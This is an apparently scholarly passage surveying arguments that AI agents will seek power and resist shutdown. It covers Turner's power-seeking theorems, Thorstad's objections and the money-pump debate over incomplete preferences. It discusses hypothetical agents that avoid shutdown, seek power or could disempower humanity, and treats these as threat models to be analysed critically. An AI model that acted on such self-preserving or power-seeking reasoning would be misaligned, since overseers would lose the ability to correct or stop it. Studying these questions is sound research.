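A utility function that depends only on the result ranks three results, two of which require staying on. One that depends on the complete history of actions and observations ranks four histories, two after each first press. Four different utilities can be assigned to these histories in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways. In 12 of these, the history with the highest utility starts with left, and in the other 12 it starts with right.

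Exchanging the utilities of "left, left" and "right, left", and those of "left, right" and "right, right", turns every utility function that favored shutting down into one that favors staying on, and the reverse, so neither kind can outnumber the other. The same exchange works between any two first presses when there are k buttons and T presses, because k^(T−1) histories begin with each first press, whether or not the later presses have any effect.

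In Turner's example, an agent flips the pixels of a small image, and one opening move freezes the image permanently. With four pixels and three moves, freezing allows only one sequence of observations, while any other opening move allows 4² = 16. If utility depends only on observations, at least 16 out of every 17 permuted utility functions rank such a move at least as high as freezing. If utility also depends on the agent's actions, freezing and any other opening move each allow 16 histories, and the preference for keeping control disappears.

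The count is even because it includes pressing a dead button as an action. If an agent that is off takes no actions, only one history follows shutdown, and four of the six assignments again favor staying on. That is a reasonable way to describe a machine without power, but it doesn't fit a prisoner, who can still pace the cell in many ways without affecting anything outside. An agent that has lost control of the world but can still move has as many histories ahead of it as before.

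Turner concluded, as Shah had with his example of a twitching robot, that coherence does not constrain an agent's behavior if the agent can have preferences about its actions as well as their results.

Defining goals over states alone does not always restore the asymmetry. As with Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, the asymmetry disappears if every state contains a full record of the past, because each sequence of actions then leads to a different state.

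Someone who wants a clean kitchen is far more likely to give a robot a goal about the kitchen than one about the order in which it moves its joints. But as Shah pointed out, this reason to expect machines to have goals about results comes from what people build, not from coherence.

### Choosing without optimizing

Turner and colleagues expected their conclusions to extend beyond optimal policies. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, proved an extension by replacing optimality with a property they call retargetability. They start with a decision procedure that has some adjustable parameter θ, such as a reward function. Let f(A | θ) be the probability that the agent brings about one of the outcomes in the set A. The procedure is retargetable from A to B if there is a permutation φ such that, for every θ,

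f(A | θ) > f(B | θ) implies f(A | φ·θ) < f(B | φ·θ)

One rearrangement of the parameter thus turns every setting that favors A into a setting that favors B. If n rearrangements do this and never produce the same setting twice, then among the rearranged versions of any setting, at least n times as many favor B as favor A.

In the small example, A contains Off, and B contains X and Y. Turner and Tadepalli work through the same structure in the video game *Pac-Man*, with death by ghost in place of Off and two pieces of fruit in place of the rooms. They apply several decision rules to the rewards 10, 5 and 0. The table below gives the probability of staying on. Each row covers two assignments, because swapping the two rooms' rewards makes no difference.

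| Reward for Off | Picks the highest | Picks the lowest | Favors higher rewards, with some randomness | Picks at random among rewards of 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 0.007 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.993 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 1 |

An agent following the rule in the fourth column chooses each end state with probability proportional to e raised to the power of its reward. It favors staying on in four of the six assignments, as do the maximizer and an agent that seeks the lowest reward. The agent in the last column accepts anything good enough. It favors staying on in two assignments and is indifferent in the other four, so its tendency to stay on is weaker, but it never favors shutting down.

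All four rules still use a utility function, and Turner and Tadepalli prove a general result for rules that depend only on the expected utilities of the options. Their central theorem does not require expected utilities. In one of their examples, the agent's parameter is a whole number from 1 to 6, and the agent dies if the number is 1 and lives otherwise. An agent that ignores its parameter and picks an end state at random also qualifies, since it picks a room two times out of three. The theorem excludes an agent that chooses death whatever its parameter.

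Whether retargetability favors survival also depends on what the reward is defined over, as an example from the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* shows. The player can move up, down, left or right, or jump. Suppose that the player dies unless it starts by climbing down a ladder. If the reward depends on where the player ends up, most reward functions favor climbing down, because the rest of the game lies that way. If the reward depends on the first action itself, at least four times as many permuted reward functions favor one of the four fatal actions as favor the ladder. A retargetable procedure can therefore tend toward death. Accordingly, Turner and Tadepalli list retargetability over actions, rather than final outcomes, among the cases in which their results are less worrying.

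The theorem's definition therefore no longer includes a goal about states, but some version of one is still needed to conclude that agents seek power. If the outcomes are complete histories, the maximizer in the button example is retargetable in both directions, so the theorem implies only that the two counts are equal.

Turner and Tadepalli also use *Montezuma's Revenge* to discuss reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm adjusts a system according to the rewards it receives. One well-known algorithm from 2015 never learned to leave the first room, so changing the rewards outside that room could not alter its behavior, and it was not retargetable toward the rest of the game. A later algorithm explored much further. If it would stay in the first room for a key when keys earned more reward than swords, it would leave to find a sword if the two rewards were swapped. Turner and Tadepalli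 speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, because people value methods that can produce agents for many tasks.

### Four kinds of assumption and the resource premise

| Result | How the agent chooses | What its goals are about | Environment | Sense of "most" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benson-Tilsen and Soares | finds a best strategy | final states of regions, added up | finite, with known results | none; covers all goals that meet the conditions |
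| Turner and colleagues | follows an optimal policy | states | finite and fully visible, with matching sets of options | permuted reward functions |
| Turner on coherent preferences | takes the option it prefers under the axioms | outcomes and gambles over them | finitely many outcomes, with matching sets of options | permuted preferences |
| Turner on histories | maximizes utility | actions and observations | finitely many steps, no chance | permuted utility functions, evenly split |
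| Turner and Tadepalli | any retargetable procedure | whatever the parameter can be permuted over | can be infinite for the central theorem | permuted parameter settings |

The first three results assume that the agent has consistent preferences over outcomes and acts on them. This is roughly I1, the premise that capable agents maximize expected utility over outcomes, so using any of these results to support C1 would make the combined argument circular.

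The circularity is more limited than it looks, though. Only the order of the three numbers in the table of rewards matters. If we replace 10, 5 and 0 with 1,000, 2 and 1, four assignments still favor staying on. An agent could have such a ranking and still be inconsistent about risk, like the people who pay two pennies to leave a switch where it was. One could assume that the agent has a ranking, infer from the count that it probably has a use for options, and then argue that it will learn to handle gambles consistently so as not to waste its options. That argument is not circular, but it would not persuade someone who doubts that the agent has a ranking, which the simplest money pumps are meant to establish.

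A coherence argument based on these theorems would also need to connect options to a tradeable good. The theorems imply that a resource is useful when it gives the agent access to an end state it could not otherwise reach. If no fruit costs more than two dollars and the agent will eat only one, the second dollar is useful under most rankings of the fruits, but the tenth is useful under none. The fruit buyer in the money pump starts with ten dollars and loses three, so it can still afford any fruit. The loss matters only if the agent has a use for those three dollars, and counting goals can establish such a use only if the world has enough different things to buy.

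Turner and Tadepalli's theorem doesn't assume that the agent maximizes anything, so it looks like the best candidate for an independent source of C1. But the theorem is about where agents end up, and C1 is about what they prefer. An agent that chooses its final bank balance at random from the whole-dollar amounts from $0 to $9 ends up with some money nine times out of ten, and it is retargetable in their sense. Yet it doesn't mind being poor, and nobody could show it that a series of trades had left it worse off. If we exclude such agents by requiring agents to prefer some outcomes to others and choose accordingly, we again assume part of what the coherence argument was supposed to prove.

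### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad does not dispute the mathematics of the 2021 theorem, but in a 2026 paper he argues that it supports claims other than the fear that artificial agents will seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. In Turner and colleagues' sense of "power", a more powerful agent is better placed to achieve whatever goals it has, which might include helping people or saving the whales. An agent intent on taking over would also avoid shutdown, so Thorstad considers shutdown avoidance a step in explaining how a takeover might succeed, not a reason to expect an attempt.

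Turner and colleagues concede much of this. They write that their results don't prove superintelligent agents will seek power, and that they don't yet understand when power-seeking agents will tend to disempower others. The objection is less damaging to the resource premise, which requires much less than a takeover.

Thorstad next replaces the environment's single Off state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move between freely but never leave. Each state corresponds to some harmless internal activity, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, its options contain a copy of the options in either room, and the theorem implies that most reward functions favor entering it. With eight dream states and two rooms, all with different rewards, the best state is in Dreamland in eight cases out of ten.

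He thinks this leaves the theorem's defenders with two unattractive answers. If they accept that most agents would go to Dreamland, then telling agents about Dreamland is an easy remedy for the danger. If they say that a sophisticated agent would regard all the dream states as much the same, they give up the way of counting that made shutdown look unpopular.

The second answer is better than he allows. A defender can keep the method and count only the differences that matter to the agent's goals. Turner has analyzed agents whose rewards depend on a few features of a state, such as the shape they are standing on, and for these agents we should count features rather than states. If every dream state must have the same reward, Dreamland counts as one state, and four of the six assignments favor the rooms. But the count then depends on which features matter to the agent's goals, and we can't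 learn that from the theorem. Ngo found the same gap in coherence arguments, which do not determine what counts as the same outcome.

The first answer has a weakness that Thorstad does not discuss. In his model, nothing outside Dreamland can disturb it. But a real Dreamland would run on computers that need electricity, so an agent that wanted to count sheep forever would have a reason to secure the power supply before entering.

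Thorstad's last objection is that permuted goals tell us little about how any particular agent will act, because an agent maximizes the values it has, not rearranged versions of them. The argument may rest on the idea that the agent could easily have had other values, so that an agent willing to shut down is a lucky accident. Thorstad compares this to his own choice between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Exchanging the two numbers gives a possible set of values, but not one he could easily have had. Adding blackmail and murder to his options increases the number of permutations that favor crime without making him much more likely to commit one.

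A small calculation supports him. Let q be the probability that training gives an agent a goal picked without regard to which end state is which. Let p be the probability that the agent stays on against its designers' wishes if training works some other way. With N rooms,

P(stays on) = (1 − q) · p + q · N/(N + 1)

If p is 0 and q is 10 percent, two rooms make the total 6.7 percent, and a thousand make it just under 10 percent. Adding options can't push the probability above q, which depends on how people design and train the agent. Thorstad made this complaint in his 2024 paper, arguing that we want to know what will happen given the choices designers are likely to make, but the theorem assumes nothing about those choices.

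Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some permuted versions of a goal may be more likely than others, and that designers usually try to specify good reward functions. They argue that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't reward seeking power in harmful ways. That may be true, but it is a claim about how training goes wrong, and counting permutations does not establish it. The 2022 theorem doesn't establish it either, because it counts settings of a parameter without accounting for how likely people are to choose each one.

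In May 2023, Turner raised a different doubt about his earlier work. He added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a post about the 2021 result, calling it "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment." He thought it gave a badly unrealistic picture of what reward does in training. Rewards adjust a system's behavior, but the system need not end up wanting reward or sharing the goal that the reward function describes. Turner and Tadepalli had already made this point in a footnote, and had only speculated that different reward functions would train different internal goals into an agent. Without some such link between reward functions and goals, we cannot learn from permuting the rewards how many of the resulting agents would want to stay on.

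## What follows if the resource is granted: incomplete preferences and money pumps, 2019 to 2023

Suppose an agent wants more of some tradeable good and never wastes it, for whatever reason. The coherence argument then depends on C2, the claim that any agent that doesn't act as an expected-utility maximizer will waste the good in some sequence of choices. Omohundro and Yudkowsky wrote as though mathematicians had proved this. In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that nobody has, and that C2 is false. He says an agent can value money, never lose any for nothing, and still fail to maximize expected utility, because it doesn't rank some of its options against each other.

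### The theorems behind the claim

Thornley went through the results that writers on AI had cited and compared each with C2.

| Result | What it establishes | Why it falls short of C2 |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern | An agent maximizes expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms | It has no bearing on waste |
| Savage | A similar equivalence, which also derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences | It has no bearing on waste |
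| Dutch book arguments | Agents whose beliefs break the rules of probability will accept bets that guarantee a loss | They constrain beliefs, not preferences |
| Cox | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions work like probabilities | It constrains beliefs, not preferences |
| Complete class theorem | A policy is undominated if and only if it maximizes expected utility for some suitable probabilities | It assumes complete and transitive preferences |

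The complete class theorem comes closest, because it concerns dominated policies. But its proof starts by writing a policy as a list of the utilities it yields in each circumstance. An agent that can't rank some outcomes has no such list, so the proof doesn't apply to it.

Several readers disliked the title. One compared it to saying there are no impossibility theorems about voting because their assumptions don't always hold. Thornley replied that he was using "coherence theorem" as earlier authors had, to mean a theorem that states C2. Another complaint was that nobody expects a real AI system to satisfy the axioms in all of its behavior. Thornley answered that he was attacking a weaker claim, that every agent that isn't a maximizer would waste something in at least one possible situation.

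### Two careers and a dollar

Someone choosing between becoming a doctor and becoming a lawyer, each at $50,000 a year, may prefer neither. If they are indifferent, they should prefer the doctor's job at $50,001. But most people would not choose a career for an extra dollar a year. Thornley calls a lack of preference that a small raise doesn't change a preferential gap, and completeness rules it out.

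A person with this gap still values money. They would rather be a doctor earning $50,001 than a doctor earning $50,000, and the same goes for being a lawyer. They therefore satisfy C1, the premise that the agent prefers more of some tradeable good to less.

The gap seems to expose them to a loss. Suppose they hold an offer of the doctor's job at $50,000. They can swap it for the lawyer's job at $50,000, then swap that for the doctor's job at $49,999. They have no preference against either swap, but if they make both, they end up with the job they started with at a salary one dollar lower.

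But they don't have to make both. Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing an option you like less than one you have already turned down. Under this policy, someone who gave up the doctor's job at $50,000 will refuse it at $49,999 and become a lawyer. This doesn't go against their preferences, because they have no preference between law and the lower-paid doctor's job.

The policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences if the agent knows what offers are coming, can predict its own choices, and has transitive strict preferences. Suppose the agent turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. It would not have turned down X if both were worse than X, so at least one of them, say Y, is not. The policy requires it to take Y only when Z is worse than X. In that case the agent cannot prefer Z to Y, because by transitivity Y would then be worse than X too.

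The policy needs an amendment to handle chance. Suppose the agent turns down $100 for a gamble it prefers, loses, and is then offered $99. The original policy would forbid taking the $99, because the agent turned down $100 earlier. When a commenter raised a case like this, Thornley restricted the policy to situations in which no uncertainty has been resolved since the agent turned the option down.

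He also came to doubt that it is reasonable to assume AI systems will know their future offers. Without that assumption, he conceded, there may be a working money pump for transitivity. But complete preferences don't protect an agent that doesn't know its future offers either. Someone may give up a $50,000 job expecting one that pays $50,001, then find that only $49,999 is on offer.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that whenever an agent can't compare two goods, he would swap them in whichever direction helped to complete a money pump, and he didn't expect the agent to object. This is a fair assumption about an indifferent agent, but another commenter pointed out that an agent with a gap in its preferences may well object. Thornley's policy specifies when it should.

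### Four job offers

Gustafsson has a stronger money pump for completeness. He agrees that the two swaps make a poor scheme for an exploiter, since the victim may take the law job and refuse the second swap. But he thinks the agent has no good reason to refuse. By then the doctor's job at $50,000 is gone, so it is a sunk cost, and only the options still open should matter. If so, taking the doctor's job at $49,999 can't be the mistake, and the mistake must have been giving it up at $50,000. Gustafsson infers that an agent should never take a step that might leave it worse off than it could be now and can't leave it better off.

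An agent that is cautious in this way can be made to pay. For example, it might have the doctor's job at $50,000 and know that it will receive up to four offers. Accepting one ends the series.

| Offer | If the agent accepts | If it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | doctor at $49,999 | offer 2 |
| 2 | doctor at $49,998 | offer 3 |
| 3 | lawyer at $50,000 | offer 4 |
| 4 | lawyer at $49,999 | doctor at $50,000 |

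The agent has no preference at offer 4, so it might accept or refuse. Refusing offer 3, the lawyer's job at $50,000, therefore risks ending up with the same job at $49,999, with no chance of anything it prefers, so the cautious agent accepts. Knowing this, it sees offer 2 as a choice between being a doctor on $49,998 and a lawyer on $50,000, and again it might accept or refuse. Refusing offer 1 therefore risks ending up as a doctor on $49,998, with no chance of anything it prefers to being a doctor on $49,999. It accepts offer 1 and loses a dollar it could have kept by refusing every offer.

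Thornley replies that an agent with his policy would never take the lawyer's job at $49,999 after refusing it at $50,000. Refusing offer 3 is then safe, and the rest of the reasoning no longer follows. He adds that Gustafsson can appeal to a principle that the past shouldn't matter because he is asking what rationality requires. A coherence argument about AI is a prediction, so it needs the premise that capable agents will in fact ignore what they have turned down. It is hard to see why they would, since remembering protects them. One commenter pointed out that the policy uses memory, which is itself a resource.

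Gustafsson also objects to agents that escape money pumps by sticking to a plan, arguing that it is irrational to follow a plan when you prefer to abandon it. This objection works well against the fruit buyer with circular tastes, who would have to keep an apple while preferring the quince on offer. It is much weaker against the would-be doctor, who never has to refuse anything they prefer.

### Petersen's rule for plans

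Yudkowsky added in the comments that an agent follows a dominated strategy when it passes up free money, not only when it loses money. Suppose the swap into law leads to an offer of the doctor's job at $50,001. Someone who keeps the original job at $50,000 has missed a free dollar. As worded, Thornley's policy doesn't prevent this, because it applies only after the agent has turned something down.

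Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proposes a rule for comparing whole plans to address both kinds of waste. The agent looks at every plan still open to it and discards any it likes less than another. It then discards any remaining plan that is worse than one available earlier, and may choose any plan that is left. In the example, the agent rules out being a doctor on $50,000 at the start because it could be a doctor on $50,001, so it ends up either as a doctor on $50,001 or as a lawyer.

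Petersen proves, contrary to C2, that an agent following this rule never accepts a sure loss or forgoes a sure gain, including in decisions that involve chance. The proofs require only that no cycle in the agent's preferences contains a strict preference, which is a weaker condition than transitivity. It excludes the fruit buyer but not the would-be doctor.

### Groups that trade only by agreement

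Wentworth had reached a similar view in 2019, in the post *Why Subagents?* He described an agent that won't trade anchovy pizza for mushroom, or mushroom for anchovy. No utility function over toppings describes this agent, but it isn't necessarily wasting anything. A group whose members can each veto a trade behaves this way, and so does a market, where people trade only if both sides agree.

Suppose that Ann and Bob each maximize a utility function, and that the pair changes its arrangements only when neither objects.

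| Arrangement | Ann's utility | Bob's utility |
|---|---|---|
| P | 5 | 5 |
| P+ | 6 | 6 |
| Q | 7 | 4 |

Bob vetoes a move from P to Q, and Ann vetoes a move from Q to P. If the pair had a single utility function, it would have to assign P and Q equal utility. Both would accept a move from P to P+, so P+ would need higher utility than P, and therefore higher than Q. But Ann also vetoes a move from Q to P+, so no utility function for the pair fits all these choices. Even so, if P and Q are the only arrangements available, neither is wasteful, since no change would be better for both people.

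In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and Lorell withdrew the claim and argued that incomplete preferences do imply a dominated strategy. In the table, for example, if the pair is at P and can reach P+ only through Q, Bob's veto keeps them at P, although both prefer P+. Petersen answered that the problem comes from considering trades one at a time and refusing any that isn't a clear improvement. Ann and Bob could agree in advance to go through Q, as long as Ann is bound to leave it again.

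Advance agreements can also make a group look more like a single maximizer. Suppose a coin toss will bring either an offer worth +3 to Ann and −1 to Bob, or one worth −1 to Ann and +3 to Bob. Without an agreement, Bob would veto the first offer and Ann the second. If they agree beforehand to accept whichever comes, each gains 1 on average, and they act as if they were maximizing the sum of their utilities. In the discussion under Petersen's post, Wentworth suggested that an agent with incomplete preferences would commit to such bargains and so fill the gaps in its preferences, though he said he had never worked through the mathematics.

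How far this goes depends on which offers the agent expects. If the only possible offer favors Ann, Bob gets nothing in return for agreeing, and both accepting and refusing remain efficient. Ann might pay him to agree, but she can do so only because they each have their own money. A person torn between two careers has one salary, which can't be transferred from their concern for prestige to their concern for helping people.

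### What an observer would see

Wentworth's other objection to Petersen was that an agent following the rule picks a plan at the start and then acts as if its preferences were complete. This mattered to both of them because Thornley hopes to use preferential gaps to design AI systems that won't spend resources on preventing or causing their own shutdown. Wentworth argued that the agent's behavior is what matters for that purpose.

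Petersen replied with the example of a mule that can't compare hay with water. Once it sets off toward the hay, we can predict that it will eat hay, but it was equally free to go to the water. An observer can also detect that someone can't compare two options by offering them several menus. Suppose someone who can't compare being a doctor with being a lawyer is offered a doctor's job at $50,000, a doctor's job at $50,001 and a lawyer's job at $50,000. They will take either the better-paid doctor's job or the lawyer's job. If they were indifferent between those two, they should prefer a lawyer's job at $50,001 to both, but when that job becomes available they may still choose to be a doctor.

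Past choices do narrow later ones. Someone who has turned down the doctor's job at $50,000 for law will no longer accept it at $49,999, though they might at $50,001. Petersen shows that this narrowing has a limit if options the agent had never considered keep appearing. If an agent can rank jobs by salary within medicine, within law and within teaching, but can never compare jobs across those fields, it can still pick freely among at least three options however many choices it has made. The proof assumes that if X is comparable with Y, and Y with Z, then X is comparable with Z. People's preferences about careers often don't meet this condition, since a large enough raise would tempt most people to change fields.

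Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, is less persuaded by Thornley's case. He wants a model of how very capable AI systems will behave, whereas he takes Thornley to be asking whether they will actually decide by maximizing expected utility. In a footnote, he says he suspects that the money pump for completeness succeeds for his purpose, but he doesn't develop the argument. A comment under Thornley's post suggests one such argument. An agent that remembers what it turned down will look to an observer as though it equally valued the options it first chose between. Thornley accepts that an agent with a varied enough past must act as if its preferences were complete, but he adds that this could take a very long time or never happen. A model that assumes complete preferences might therefore predict an experienced agent's behavior well but mispredict a young agent's.

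### Buying and selling prices

An agent with gaps in its preferences can put a price on things, but it needs two prices. Suppose someone compares careers by prestige and by usefulness to others, and a dollar of salary counts the same on both scales. To them, being a lawyer is worth $5,000 a year more than being a doctor by prestige, and $3,000 a year less by usefulness. They have never settled how to weigh the two scales, so they prefer one job to another only if it does better on both.

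As a doctor, they will move to law only for a raise of more than $3,000. As a lawyer, they will move to medicine only for a raise of more than $5,000. In general, let vᵢ(X) be the dollar value of X on scale i. The agent's buying price for moving from Y to X, and its selling price for moving back, are

buy = the smallest of vᵢ(X) − vᵢ(Y)

sell = the largest of vᵢ(X) − vᵢ(Y)

For a move from medicine into law, the buying price is −$3,000 and the selling price is $5,000. Anyone who wanted to move this person into law and back would have to pay them $8,000, so they can't lose money on the round trip. They also prefer a higher salary in any given job. C1 holds and there is no waste, but no single utility function describes them. The two prices are equal for every pair of jobs only if the two scales agree about every difference between jobs, and then one scale is enough.

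Wentworth's method of inferring utilities from prices assumes that the price of going back is minus the price of going. Suppose the agent does have one exact price p for moving from Y to X, for every pair. Compare X with a salary of m to Y with a salary of n. The agent prefers the first if

m − n + p > 0

The agent prefers the second job if the sum is negative and is indifferent if the sum is zero. It can therefore rank any job at any salary against any other, so its preferences are complete. An argument that starts from exact prices has assumed part of its conclusion before anyone mentions waste. This circularity is unrelated to instrumental convergence and would remain even if all agents clearly wanted money.

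Gaps between buying and selling prices are ordinary. In reply to Yudkowsky's point about free money, a commenter argued that someone who can't compare an apple with a banana will still trade the apple for a banana and $10,000. If they refuse a smaller sum, they are only behaving like a dealer who buys at one price and sells at a higher one.

Economists and statisticians have models for agents with incomplete preferences. In *The shape of incomplete preferences*, Nau drops completeness from a standard set of axioms and gets a set of expected utilities instead of one. In *Identification of Incomplete Preferences*, Beresteanu and Rigotti (2025) give each option an upper and a lower utility. They show how data on people's choices could refute the hypothesis that everyone's preferences are complete, and apply their methods to the 2018 midterm elections in Ohio. One of Thornley's readers suggested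 that a theorem deriving a set of utility functions from the avoidance of waste would deserve to be called a coherence theorem. Such a theorem would support a weaker conclusion than C4, the claim that capable agents act as expected-utility maximizers.

### Pumps for the other axioms

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem has four axioms, and a full coherence argument has to show that violating any of them leads to waste. Gustafsson treats the axioms one by one.

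| Axiom | How an agent might break it | Gustafsson's argument |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | It can't rank two careers, even with a dollar added to one | A money pump, if past options don't matter |
| Transitivity | It can't taste one lump of sugar more or less in coffee, but prefers three lumps to one | A money pump that assumes completeness |
| Independence | It prefers A to B, but prefers a ticket for B to an equally good chance of A | A money pump; the version that the theorem needs also assumes completeness and transitivity |
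| Continuity | It prefers two candy bars to one, but won't accept any risk of death for the second | Almost a money pump |

In the money pump for independence, an agent holds a ticket that gives it B if a coin lands heads, and it knows it could then swap B for A. It prefers A to B, so it would swap, which makes its ticket effectively a ticket for A. But it prefers a ticket for B to a ticket for A, so it pays a penny for a ticket for B that doesn't allow the swap, although it could have had B for nothing by declining to swap. This version needs neither completeness nor transitivity, but it shows only that the agent shouldn't reverse its preference when a coin toss comes first. The theorem requires the agent to keep its preference, so it must also rule out having no preference between the two tickets, and that requires completeness.

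Continuity is harder to defend. Let A be two candy bars, B one candy bar and C death, and suppose the agent prefers B to every gamble between A and C, however small the risk of C. Let A− be two candy bars minus a penny, which the agent still prefers to B. For every probability p below 1, it then prefers

A− to a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise

The agent will pay a penny to remove a 10 percent risk of death, and the same amount to remove a risk of 0.01 percent or one in a trillion. It gets some benefit for each penny, however small, so this is not a sure loss. Bales doubts that capable systems would avoid such payments. An AI system might regard the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad and pay a fixed amount to remove any chance of it. He thinks it would be reasonable either to keep continuity as a simplifying assumption or to use an existing model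 that drops it. Some of those models also drop completeness.

### Losses without a common currency

In each of these pumps, the agent ends up with a slightly worse version of something it could have had. The difference has been money in the examples so far, but Gustafsson requires only that the worse version be certainly inferior in some respect the agent cares about and otherwise the same. He also assumes that whenever an agent prefers one thing to another, it would still prefer a slightly worse version of the first to the second.

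The fruit buyer who prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince and a quince to an apple can lose out in this way without spending anything. The buyer has a sound apple and knows it will be offered a slightly bruised apple, then a pear, then a quince, until it accepts one. It would accept the quince, because it prefers a quince to its apple. Refusing the pear would therefore leave it with the quince, so it would accept the pear. Refusing the bruised apple would therefore leave it with the pear, and it prefers even a bruised apple to a pear. It accepts the bruised apple, though it could have kept the sound one by refusing all three offers. Foresight doesn't help the buyer here, although it would have let the buyer escape the original three trades.

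The pump requires only that this agent dislike bruises a little. In another cycle, the loss could be a late delivery or a noisy room. No single good has to matter to every agent, or even to one agent in all its choices, so the premise doesn't need support from instrumental convergence, and the two arguments don't form a circle.

The margin assumption is stronger than C1 in one respect, though. An agent that always puts money first and uses its taste in fruit only to break ties will always prefer more money to less. But it will never pay a cent to trade one fruit for another, however circular its taste in fruit is. Wanting a resource doesn't expose an agent to a money pump unless the agent will also give up some of that resource for other things.

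An agent that cares only about which of the three fruits it has, and can't tell a bruised apple from a sound one, also escapes the pump. Gustafsson counts the margin assumption as a requirement of rationality. Bales notes that in a prediction about machines it becomes a claim about how they will behave, and that someone could doubt whether a finite system draws such fine distinctions. Someone who knows nothing about an agent's tastes can't say which bruise it would mind, so a resource that almost every agent wants could help a defender of coherence arguments guess where an unfamiliar agent is vulnerable, but the logic of the pump doesn't depend on such convergence.

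Shah's problem also arises with the bruised apple. The fruit buyer might prefer a pear to a bruised apple if it could have kept a sound apple instead, and it would then refuse the first offer. Gustafsson answers that two outcomes should count as the same whenever rationality requires indifference between them. That is a judgment about what an agent may reasonably care about, and a machine might care about something else.

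A commenter under Thornley's post objected that money pump arguments rank the wish not to pay for nothing above the circular preferences, which is also the difficulty with Omohundro's example of the driver. Another commenter had considered replying that money pumps also show how an agent can leak resources, but admitted that this begs the question too, since an agent can always come to enjoy the leak, "transmuting a 'leak' into an 'expenditure'." The second commenter then suggested that an agent happy to leak time and energy is at least less worrying, because it competes less strongly for them.

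## From useful resources to agents that do not waste them, 2021 to 2026

A lost dollar or a bruised apple counts against an agent's choices only if the agent would act to avoid it. The usefulness of dollars and apples doesn't show that the agent would. Thorstad uses "Goal Realization" for the claim about usefulness and "Goal Pursuit" for the claim about acting on it. He notes that several recent authors define instrumental convergence as Goal Realization and then assume or argue that Goal Pursuit follows.

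He targets a stronger claim, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which adds that agents would pursue things like power far enough to permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. A coherence argument requires C1, the premise that the agent prefers more of some tradeable good to less, and C3, the premise that capable agents don't waste that good. Together, these require less of an agent than either kind of pursuit does. Someone who would never work an extra hour for money can satisfy both premises by not giving money away for nothing. Similarly, an agent exploited by a simple money pump could have kept its money by refusing to trade.

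Still, C3 is a prediction about what agents do, and Goal Realization doesn't provide one. As Thorstad points out, many arguments for the missing step assume something like expected-utility maximization, and a defender of coherence arguments who did the same would be reasoning in a circle. Thorstad doesn't make this charge. He says only that the assumption may not be obvious, and he cites the 2025 journal version of Bales's *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*

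### Bales on the costs of consistency

Bales calls an agent exploitable if someone could lead it through a series of trades to a guaranteed loss. The premise that advanced AI systems will not be exploitable, which he calls Avoidance, is close to C3. In support, he argues that developers work to make systems more capable, drop the less capable ones, and increasingly use AI to improve AI. If being exploitable makes a system less competent, these efforts should make systems less exploitable.

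Bales accepts that the effort will probably make systems less exploitable, but he doubts that it will make them unexploitable. Company boards face harsh competition, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. Democracies can also have circular preferences, as when one government prefers X to Y, the next prefers Y to Z, and a third prefers Z to X. Bales infers that the losses from circular preferences must be small, or that voting brings benefits that outweigh them.

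He also thinks immunity to exploitation is worth less than it seems. To exploit an AI with circular preferences about a rare mineral, someone has to know about the preferences, want to take advantage of them and have some of the mineral. An AI with perfectly consistent preferences would still be open to fraud, threats and better-informed investors. An AI might protect itself better by learning about the stock market than by removing inconsistencies from its preferences.

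Consistency also takes computing power. An agent that describes the world by 30 yes-or-no features has to distinguish 2³⁰ states, more than a billion, and each further feature doubles the number. The agent can use fewer features to make the calculation manageable, but then it ignores differences that may matter.

Bales concludes that AI systems will more closely approximate agents that avoid sure losses, especially in situations they are likely to encounter. This weakens C4, the claim that capable agents act as expected-utility maximizers, to a claim about a tendency. He adds that we can't predict anything from the model without also knowing something about the utility function. He mentions one possibility, a function that covers long periods and large areas and is hard to satisfy, such as one that assigns a point to every chess game won. An agent with such a function would probably seek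 resources.

In this argument, the interest in resources comes from expected utility and an assumption about goals. Bales does not use that interest to support Avoidance, so his argument is not circular. His case for Avoidance relies on competence, which developers can measure by their own standards without knowing whether the system minds losing anything.

### Pressure from an agent's own preferences

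Katja Grace's 2021 essay for AI Impacts describes three ways coherence arguments could affect real agents. An agent might have a reason to reform its own preferences. The people or processes that produce agents might have a reason to make them more coherent. Or coherent agents might outcompete incoherent ones. Grace concentrates on the agent's own reasons.

In her example, a program called Assistant-Bot offers to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It agrees to upgrade to a $7 membership that includes morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week and can't attend the morning classes.

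Shah's construction can describe this behavior as optimal, since the program may like agreeing to things. Grace replies that the relevant preferences are the ones that actually produce the behavior. Suppose the program wants its user to have a membership, to have a good one and to keep their money, but weighs these wants inconsistently across comparisons. It is then giving away $52 a year for nothing, and its preference for money gives it a reason to change.

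Two agents that behave alike today may behave differently later if only one of them has conflicting preferences. Grace compares them to two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy to stay and talk, while the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. The second couple is more likely to drive off eventually.

Grace guesses that an agent indifferent to buying a red ball at any price from ten to fifteen blue balls is more likely to reform by settling on a price of twelve than by developing a desire for one exact sequence of purchases. It would then want roughly what it wanted before, but waste less in getting it. She expects such changes to make agents more goal-directed on average. She doesn't know how strong the pressure to reform is, and points out that people still make inconsistent choices in the Allais experiment after hundreds of thousands of years.

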